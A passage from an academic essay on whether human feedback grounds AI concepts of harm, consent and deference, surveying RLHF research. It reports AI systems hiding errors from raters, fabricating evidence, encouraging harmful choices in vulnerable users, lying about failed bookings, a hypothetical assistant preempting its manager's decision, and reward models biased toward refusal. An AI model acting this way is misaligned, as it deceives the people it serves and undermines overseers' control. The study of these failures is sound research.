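The labels changed the model's behaviour. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from Anthropic, reports that a model trained on both kinds of comparison was significantly more harmless than one trained only to be helpful. It is less clear what the model learned from that training. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on harmlessness or mainly on helpfulness, it did much worse than chance at judging the other quality.

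A reward model trained only on harmlessness data did worse than chance at picking the more useful of two harmless answers, so it tended to score the less useful one higher. If it had learned only about harm, it should have performed at about chance. The less harmful response to a request for help with a robbery is often a refusal, so the model probably learned to favour refusals in general. Training on a mixture of harmlessness and helpfulness data largely corrected this, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. The mixture contained cases where refusing was right and cases where it was wrong, and either kind of data alone would seldom provide both.

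### The argument that feedback grounds meaning

Even if labels only adjust a model's behaviour by small steps, they might also affect what its internal states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the most developed argument for this in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that human feedback helps make it possible for a model's states to be about things in the world, regardless of how readers interpret its words. They do not claim that such a model understands anything.

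Their argument draws on a theory that philosophers developed for animals. A frog has a detector that fires when a fly passes, and frogs whose detectors helped them catch flies left more descendants. The detector carries information about flies, and evolution preserved it for that reason. According to the theory, the detector's activity represents flies because both of these things are true. The evolutionary history also explains how the frog can be wrong. When the detector fires at a pellet, it fails to do what evolution selected it to do.

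Language models easily meet the requirement about information, because people who live in the world wrote their training text. Selection is harder to establish. Pretraining judges a prediction by whether it matches the next token, which is a standard about text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that feedback introduces a different standard. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training then strengthens whichever internal states help the model give true answers. Those states survive because they carry information about the facts, as the frog's detector did because it carried information about flies.

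Coelho Mollo and Millière regard factual accuracy as the clearest case, but they think the argument also applies to harmlessness. To avoid harmful answers, a model has to be sensitive to what its answers could cause. If training selected a state for tracking harm, that state would represent harm even when the model misjudged a particular case.

The philosopher Grindrod objects that feedback is a minor adjustment to a model that is already impressive after pretraining, so it would be odd if feedback determined whether the model's states were about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states represent anything are separate questions. Many simple animals have such states, and a complex system could produce impressive results without them.

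They also suggest, more cautiously, that pretraining alone is sometimes enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that recorded whose pieces were on which squares. When researchers altered one of these states, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to a few domains, because games have fixed rules and ordinary text does not. Relational terms differ from Othello in another way, because a complete transcript of a conversation seldom determines whether somebody was harmed, whereas a complete list of moves determines where every piece is.

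On this theory, two identical systems with different histories can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained model. They hold that the untrained model's internal states would be about nothing, although it would give the same answers. If a clinic installed both models, both would approve the same operations and make the same mistakes. A dispute about grounding in this sense is therefore unlikely to help the clinic decide which model to trust.

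### What the raters actually selected for

Unlike the judges in the example about truthful answers, the real raters did not always know which answer was more accurate. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work. To that extent, training favoured states that tracked whether a link looked convincing.

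Harmlessness labels have a similar weakness, because a model can learn raters' consistent mistakes. Suppose raters choose the less harmful response in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and choose the more harmful one in the other 100 because it has a soothing tone. An internal state that tracks harm perfectly would match their choices 900 times. A state that also accounted for their preference for soothing answers could match all 1,000, so training would favour it. If the 100 mistakes followed no pattern, no state could predict them. They would slow learning down, but tracking harm would still be the best available policy.

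It is then unclear whether the resulting state represents harm or whatever leads raters to choose as they do. The same problem arises for the frog, because its detector might represent flies or only small dark moving things. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the contents of a model's states may be "partly or fully alien" and fail to match human concepts. A state shaped by harmlessness labels might be grounded in a mixture of danger, rudeness and awkwardness for which people have no word, rather than in harm.

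### The objection that the connection is borrowed

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that even accurate raters cannot pass on their connection to the world. The essay, in a journal issue dated 2023, responds to a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the animal that represents the flies also suffers from its mistakes. With human feedback, the model receives only the rater's verdict on a piece of text, as a number, and not her experience of the world. In Cojocariu's view, the model learns to match her judgements without having its own connection to the world.

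He adds that the model's trained states do not respond to the things they are supposed to be about. The frog's detector stops firing if the fly disappears. People's encounters with fire helped produce the text that shaped the model, but putting out a fire does not change the model's parameters.

Cojocariu illustrates the difference with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until developers train it on the settlers' own writing. The example overstates the problem, since a current model would probably change its advice if its prompt mentioned Mars, though someone would have to mention it. Harmlessness labels collected on Earth would mark "open a window" as safe, much as the fixed scores for two drugs became misleading once the manufacturers changed what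 the drugs did.

A state can track something in the world even if it was trained on someone else's standard. A sniffer dog rewarded for finding explosives does not know what they do to people, and it suffers nothing from a bomb it misses in training, but its alarm still tracks explosives. It can do this because it smells the suitcase for itself, whereas a model usually has only somebody's description. The lack of direct contact is therefore a more serious difficulty for language models than the dependence on human judges.

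How serious the problem is depends on the relation. Like the octopus, the model directly receives the words people use to give or refuse consent in writing, even if it doesn't receive the reasons behind them. Harm, however, usually occurs after the conversation has ended.

### Designers' intentions as the source of content

The conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that what a model's states represent depends on what people want the model to do, regardless of how it was trained. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if developers trained it only to predict text. A component inside the chatbot has a function if it helps answer those questions.

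A component can have a function even if the people involved don't know that it exists. Roman builders made concrete that lasted unusually well in seawater because minerals in it formed plate-like structures that resisted cracking. The builders could not have conceived of these structures. According to the abstract, the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that was how the minerals served the builders' purpose.

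The proposal fits how researchers study the insides of models, since they usually want to know how a component helps or hinders the task people now use the model for. It also gives a different answer about the untrained model that matches a trained one by chance. That model's components could acquire functions as soon as a clinic used it to protect patients.

However, good intentions do not ensure that any component of a system represents harm. The minerals' function was what they did, which was to form plates, while resisting seawater was the purpose of the concrete as a whole. Similarly, a clinic may use a model to prevent harm to patients, but if the component that contributes to this works by detecting alarming words, then its function is to detect alarming words. If a patient came to harm, the clinic's intention would make it correct to say that the system had failed, but it would not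 show that anything in the system represented harm.

People's intentions can also conflict. The developer may want a model to avoid harm to everyone, the company that deploys it may care only about its customers, and a user may want help with a burglary. A theory that lets designers, deployers and users all confer functions on a model needs a way to resolve these conflicts. Training on feedback raises a similar problem, since the developer has to choose whose ratings to use.

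### Written definitions

A rater who receives no definition of "harmful" has to decide who could be harmed, what to compare the outcome with, and whether it matters that the person agreed. Raters may decide these questions differently, and their labels do not record what they decided. A written rule can specify the answers.

Under one possible rule, an answer is harmful if it leaves someone worse off than a refusal would have. A refusal can then never be harmful, because it would be compared with itself. If a user asks what to do about a friend's overdose and the assistant declines to answer, the refusal counts as harmless even if the friend dies. A different rule might compare each answer with the best one the assistant could have given. Under that rule, the refusal is harmful, and so is any advice that falls short of the best. Both rules could fit most labels from conversations about bank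 robberies, where refusing is usually the best answer.

Anthropic moved towards written rules soon after its work with crowdworkers. In *Constitutional AI*, its researchers used human feedback only to make a model helpful. To make it harmless, they wrote a list of principles and had a model use them to judge and revise answers. The list replaced thousands of separate choices with a text that people can read and criticise.

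A list of principles still depends on how the model understands the words in it. If the model is told only to choose the less harmful of two answers, it has to supply its own baseline, as the crowdworkers did, and it will draw on the usage it learned in pretraining. Such a principle can work well for typical cases, where that usage is settled, but unusual cases need a more specific one. No principle, however detailed, can supply the facts of a case, such as who typed the "yes" in a patient's record.

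### Learning from what happens to the person affected

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* combines a written definition with learning, in a simulated world simple enough for exact proofs. One network, the "mother", raises another, the "child". People in this world get thirsty and ask for water, and each request expires after two steps. The child can bring water or do its own task for a reward. The water is sometimes poisoned, but the child can replace it.

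A fixed table defines harm by what happens to the person. The grade is 0 if anyone receives poisoned water, 0.2 if a request expires and 1 if no harm occurs. Neither network can change the table, and nothing anyone says about the outcome affects the grade.

Grading only the immediate outcome would miss some harm. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child does its own task, nobody is worse off yet, but the child will no longer have time to replace the water and deliver it. The child therefore learns to score each action by the worst grade it might later receive, even if it chooses well from then on. Doing its own task scores 0.2 and replacing the water scores 1. A veto blocks any action that scores below 0.5, unless every available action does.

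The paper proves that the child cannot learn about harm if nothing in its inputs or its reward depends on which outcomes are harmful. Swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" throughout the simulated world would leave the child's learned behaviour the same. The proof does not apply to language models, as the paper partly acknowledges, because their training text contains a lot of information about what hurts people.

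An experiment in which the mother was a flawed teacher is more relevant to human raters. Her rule was too cautious about one kind of action and failed to forbid a harmful one. A child that only kept her judgements made both mistakes. A child whose scores also depended on what happened to the recipients corrected both. Its score for the safe action rose to between 0.98 and 1, and its score for the harmful action fell to 0. When the child's own reward could also influence the scores, it corrected the excessive caution but exploited the gap in the mother's rule in four of five runs.

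So a learner can come to judge harm better than its teacher if it receives evidence about the people affected. The paper did not test whether this holds when the learner is also more capable than the teacher, which is the situation that worries people who expect AI systems to surpass their supervisors.

Other opinions can spoil the evidence. Suppose the table gives an outcome the grade ℓ, but a fraction f of the training weight comes from a source that calls everything harmless and so always gives 1. The learned score approaches

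(1 − f)ℓ + f.

The score reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375 for an expired request (ℓ = 0.2) and when f is 0.5 for poisoned water (ℓ = 0). The trained network matched these predictions to within 0.003. A group of raters who sincerely see nothing wrong with leaving people thirsty would have the same effect as a malicious source, and would need less influence to hide that harm than to hide the poisonings.

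When the mother learned mainly from situations that the child's behaviour produced, she appeared almost perfect, but her error across all possible actions was between 13% and 27%. Evaluating actions that the child had not taken removed the discrepancy. The crowdworkers, too, rated only responses that models had generated. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a pair of answers about how American presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly preferred a confident but subtly wrong explanation to an honest admission of ignorance. They suggest that the model failed because it had never seen such human-written examples.

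The child also had to learn about people by their roles in the relation. When a child trained with Anna and Béla identified people by name, it failed with a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. The more successful version received a description of each person's role, including whether she needed help, how much time was left and how the proposed action would affect her. There were 27 such roles, however many people lived in the world. Scores learned with two people worked for 128 without further training. The veto would have blocked every unsafe action in the 144,646 combinations of situations and actions that were checked.

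Even a child with correct scores may not act on them. If the designers replace the veto with a penalty for harm, the child compares that penalty with the reward for its own task. If bringing water earns 3 units of thanks and letting the request expire incurs a penalty of 100, the child prefers to let it expire once its own task is worth more than 103. No finite penalty is large enough for every possible reward. The veto removes harmful actions before the child considers its own reward, so the child acts on its concept of harm as long as nobody disables the veto.

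These results depend on information that the designers supplied. They gave the child the 27 roles and left the problem of recognising the same role in differently worded requests for later work. A chatbot faces that problem with every message, since it is not told in advance whether "my father needs his pills" comes from a carer or someone planning to poison him. The simulated world also shows whether Anna received clean water, while a chatbot that recommends a drug seldom learns what happened to the person who took it.

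## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

A rater can respond only to what she believes happened. Suppose the clinic's assistant books an operation because of a "yes" that a relative typed, and a nurse rates the booking. The record looks complete, so she gives it the same high score she would have given if the patient had typed the "yes". She would have scored it much lower if she had known about the relative. Training on her scores therefore teaches the assistant to make bookings that look properly authorised to a nurse. Harmlessness ratings likewise reward answers that the rater believed would harm nobody, whether or not she was right.

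Raters who agree perfectly would still give the same score to two cases they cannot tell apart, so improving agreement would not solve this problem. The problem is worse when a system can influence what raters see, because it can then raise its scores by hiding harm as well as by avoiding it.

### What the rater sees and what training rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An AI system sees everything relevant and acts, and each possible course of events has a true value for the human. She sees only part of what happens, such as a log file, and different courses of events can produce the same log. She assigns probabilities to the courses of events that could have produced it and values the log at the probability-weighted average of their true values. The more her values for two logs differ, the more likely she is to prefer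 the one she values more. The formula for this probability is essentially the same as in Anthropic's reward model.

Standard RLHF infers a human evaluator's values from her choices as though she had seen everything that happened. It therefore learns how good each sequence of events looked to her. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and logs determined entirely by what happened, RLHF selects the policy that looks best to her on average.

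In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but the human minds a hidden failure slightly more, so it subtracts 6. If the log does not mention CUDA, she cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

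Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that, when the log is silent, she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the assistant hid a failure. The silent log then looks worth 0.5 × (1 − 6) + 0.5 × 1 = −2 to her, while a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The assistant's main options have these average values:

| | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
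| Try CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy leaves errors visible, but training favours one that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The favoured policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and it makes her overestimate its results by more on average (here by 1.5). The definition does not require intent to deceive. The rater in this example is not especially gullible, since she suspects a hidden failure half the time. Training stops favouring hidden errors only when her suspicion exceeds 5/6, because a silent log then looks worse to her than a visible failure.

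A rater's suspicion can also make training reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose that only 10% of attempts at CUDA succeed and that the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the rater values this at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. A visible attempt at CUDA is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the rater can see that the assistant is hiding nothing.

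Overjustification occurs when a system gets the rater to underestimate it less but achieves less of what she wants. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that he worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if RLHF favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

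Both failures could affect consent. An assistant might leave a patient's confused remark out of the summary that a nurse rates, which would be deceptive inflation. Or it might try to reassure the nurse by making every patient confirm their agreement five times, which would delay urgent operations.

A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaved would not be misled on average, because she could work out how often failures occurred when the log showed no sign of them. But raters usually lack that knowledge, and their ratings are supposed to help control the system's behavior.

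### When the rater's values can be recovered

If designers know what a rater believes after seeing each log, they can correct for what she missed. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices then determine the true values, up to a constant that does not affect decisions, unless another set of values would lead to the same choices. Another set does so if it differs from the true values by amounts that average to zero for every log, given her beliefs, and both sets can arise from adding up rewards for individual states.

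The CUDA example has this ambiguity, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater considers the two equally likely when she sees a success, her choices fit the true values of 11 for each no better than they fit 1 for a success with errors visible and 21 for one with errors suppressed, since both pairs average 11. A learner that settled on the wrong pair would value hiding errors at 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and leaving them visible at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. It would therefore hide errors even though it had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

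In another example, the assistant installs the NumPy package, and a success leaves no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log. The rater therefore cannot tell a silent success from no attempt. But a learner can infer the value of stopping early from her other choices. If it also knows her beliefs, it can work out the value of a silent success from how she rates a silent log.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew. The correction found the best policy in three of four settings where standard RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

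The clinic is like the NumPy example if some records reveal that a relative typed the "yes". Designers can learn from the nurse's ratings of those records how bad she considers an operation without consent, and use this to interpret her ratings of unclear records. If no record ever reveals it, her ratings reflect only a mixture of operations with and without consent. In either case, if the assistant has only the same records as the nurse, learning what she values does not tell it which patients agreed.

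### Experiments with misled raters

Two groups published experiments in 2024 on whether language models learn to exploit what raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes per answer to judge whether it was correct. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests. People working without a time limit had already established the correct answers and written thorough tests for the programs.

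After RLHF, people approved the models' answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and their programs 14.3 points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of faulty programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models made up evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

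These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce such behaviour. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. But they do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead people.

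Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from their users, who were played by other language models. The users asked for help with personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and political questions. The chatbots had already been through safety training, and at first they behaved well in nearly all cases. After a few rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, because those users approved of encouragement. When the booking tool failed, which users could not see, the chatbots told them that their bookings had succeeded.

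In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers also made only some users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when this group was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, but this did little good even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling instead.

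Crowdworkers who rate answers about bank robberies are not the people who would be robbed, but collecting ratings from the people affected would not necessarily solve the problem. In the therapy-style conversations, the user who gave the approval was also the person the advice would harm. A person affected by an answer may know more about her own life than a crowdworker does, but she may not know what the answer will lead to when she rates it.

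The experiment shows what training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not how often real users do so. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they call one of the four settings unrealistic because users who took the harmful advice had a good experience. Targeting particular people should also be harder when paid raters supply the feedback, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater.

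### Rating after the consequences

One remedy is to collect ratings only after the rater knows the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this mainly with a shopping chatbot. A customer who rates the chatbot's advice straight away has to predict how well the product will suit her, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates what happens after the customer decides, and the rater sees the result before rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but designers can keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulation, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the product sound better than it is.

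Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings with hindsight. A language model gave both sets of ratings. They then tested the chatbots on 200 people, whose task was to buy a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbots had information about the products' features, but the customers had to ask for it. The researchers scored buying a product without the required feature as −1, buying nothing as 0 and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1.

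| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The customers were about equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings could not reveal which chatbot had served them better.

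Hindsight reveals harms that people can recognise once they have happened, such as paying for the wrong television, but it is less useful when harm depends on what would otherwise have happened. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a suitable product never found out. A rater who learns that a patient died after treatment B still does not know whether the patient would have survived without it. Designers could also simulate what would have happened without the treatment, but the rating would then depend on the simulation's accuracy.

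Hindsight is even less informative about consent. A patient who signed a form she did not understand may recover well and give the clinic a high rating, but neither shows that she knew what she was agreeing to. If someone explains the operation afterwards and she says she would have agreed, that does not mean she consented at the time. Hindsight can reveal a lack of consent if someone asks her what she knew when she signed, as well as how the operation turned out.

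Rating an assistant by results may even train it not to defer. Suppose the clinic's assistant opens Saturdays for operations before the manager has decided whether to, and the operations turn out to be profitable. If she rates only the result, she will reward the assistant for taking the decision away from her. To train deference, she would have to compare what the assistant did with what she had decided, and ignore the result.

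### Modelling what each side cannot see

Another remedy is to work out what the rater believed and interpret her ratings accordingly. Designers could then tell whether the nurse approved a booking because she thought the patient had agreed or because she did not care about consent. Otherwise, a system might learn from her ratings that consent is unimportant.

However, this requires a model of the nurse's beliefs. Lang and colleagues note that people infer different things from the same log, and that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex situation. They suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach, including ways to translate between different sets of features. In the clinic, such a model could include whether the patient understood the operation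 and leave out everything else that happened that day. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in the model cause only small errors in the values a learner infers, provided the ratings leave no ambiguity.

The AI system also has an incomplete view, which Lang and colleagues do not model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers systems that receive a user's text and clicks but not her beliefs, goals or feelings. A reward model that considers only the latest message cannot distinguish two users who have just typed the same words. The paper instead uses the history of the interaction to update probabilities for what the system cannot observe. This could help a system judge consent, because a "yes" from a patient who said earlier that her family was pressing her to agree is weaker evidence than the same "yes" from someone who had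 asked detailed questions. But the history will not reveal the pressure if the patient never mentions it.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from Lang and colleagues' result and considers evaluators who lack the time or capacity to study everything an agent did. Better evaluation could uncover facts that are in the agent's full record but not in the part an evaluator reads. At the clinic, it might uncover the confused remark the assistant left out of its summary, or show that the assistant ignored the manager's decision. It could not show what a patient privately understood if nobody had asked her.

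### Asking the system what it knows

If the system has information that the rater missed, the rater could ask for it, but training the system to answer truthfully runs into a similar problem. Suppose the clinic's assistant can see which phone sent each "yes", and the staff train it to answer "Did the patient herself agree?" using cases where they have established the answer. The assistant could learn to answer from all the information it has, or to predict what the staff would conclude. Both policies give the same answers in training, because the staff's conclusions about those cases are correct. But when a relative has deceived the staff, an assistant that predicts their conclusions will answer "yes", even though it has the information that would expose the deception.

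More training cases of the same kind would not help, because the two policies would agree on all of them. If the staff had got a few training cases wrong, the assistant that predicted their conclusions would score higher than the other. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and in 2024 Lang and colleagues still considered it unsolved. A solution would help with consent, deference and harm, but only where the system knows the missing fact.

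Lang and colleagues add that designers would also need to translate the system's concepts into human ones. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why this is difficult. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. If the pictures do not draw attention to the genocide, he will rank that world about the same as one without it, although he would much prefer the world without it.

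Wentworth is concerned with latent variables, which people infer instead of observing directly. Whether a patient agreed is a latent variable for the nurse. She cares about the agreement, and the typed "yes" matters to her only as evidence of it. An AI system that pursued what she observes would produce records containing a "yes", and one that pursued her estimate would try to keep her convinced that the patient agreed. To pursue the agreement itself, the system has to find what corresponds to it in its own picture of the world.

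Sometimes a person cares about something that doesn't exist. If someone cares about what happens to ghosts, for example, a system whose model of the world contains no ghosts has no obvious way to do what she wants. "Consent" is easier to match to something real, because patients do agree to things and the texts that language models learn from describe this at length. Matching the word is harder in situations that nobody has written about.

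### Options that the principal cannot conceive of

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an extreme case of this difficulty, in which ants have made people serve them. The people are supposed to do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", much as many researchers hope that an AI far more intelligent than people will do what people want by human concepts. Conitzer describes several versions of this arrangement in fictional memoirs by the ants' human servants.

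In one memoir, people feel satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the ants. The ants would consider this worse than having no people around, but they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. In another, people may only take actions that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from a colony but may not develop a drug against the fungus killing them, and many colonies collapse. In a third, people must never alter the anthill. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, and never consider that ants might have liked living on other planets in slightly different hills.

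The last memoir describes a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as people do. The council decides they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand such an option would no longer be like the ants it is trying to serve. If the council instead decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying on its own view of what is good for them.

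Whether a principal's concepts apply to options she cannot conceive of depends on the concept. It seems definite that she has not consented to such an option, at least on accounts of consent that require some understanding of the proposal. Nobody can explain the spaceship to the ants, so they have not consented to the journey, even if they walk aboard. They might be able to agree to something simpler, such as being moved, but they would not be agreeing to everything the move involves.

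Deference is difficult here because the ants have made no decision about the spaceship for people to follow. People could leave every such option alone, as they do with the drug, but then they would let the colonies die. If ants could make a broader decision, such as "keep the colony alive", people could follow that instead. That would still be deference, but it would leave almost every important choice to the people.

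Harm is the hardest case. A principal's concept of harm can apply even when she does not understand the cause. A toddler who swallows lead paint is harmed without knowing what lead is. The ants likewise do not understand the fungus, but they are familiar with its result, a dead ant. The spaceship produces a result they are not familiar with. Whether the travellers are worse off depends on how good such a life is for an ant, and the ants' previous use of the concept may not settle that.

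An externalist could reply that "harm" refers to whatever the familiar cases have in common, just as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry. A sufficiently intelligent system might then discover whether the journey is harmful. But this assumes that the familiar cases share a single underlying relation, and philosophers have not found one even for people. Conitzer makes a related point about moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. He argues that if it is true, people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligent system. But the system would then follow the moral facts, which might not match what its principals want.

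Conitzer accepts that future AI may not be as far above people as people are above ants. With enough help, people might understand its options well enough to contribute to decisions, though he doubts they would understand everything important. People can also extend their concepts to new kinds of cases. If a system could explain an unfamiliar option well enough for people to argue about it, they could decide whether to count it as harm. Until they decided, there might be no correct answer for the system to learn.
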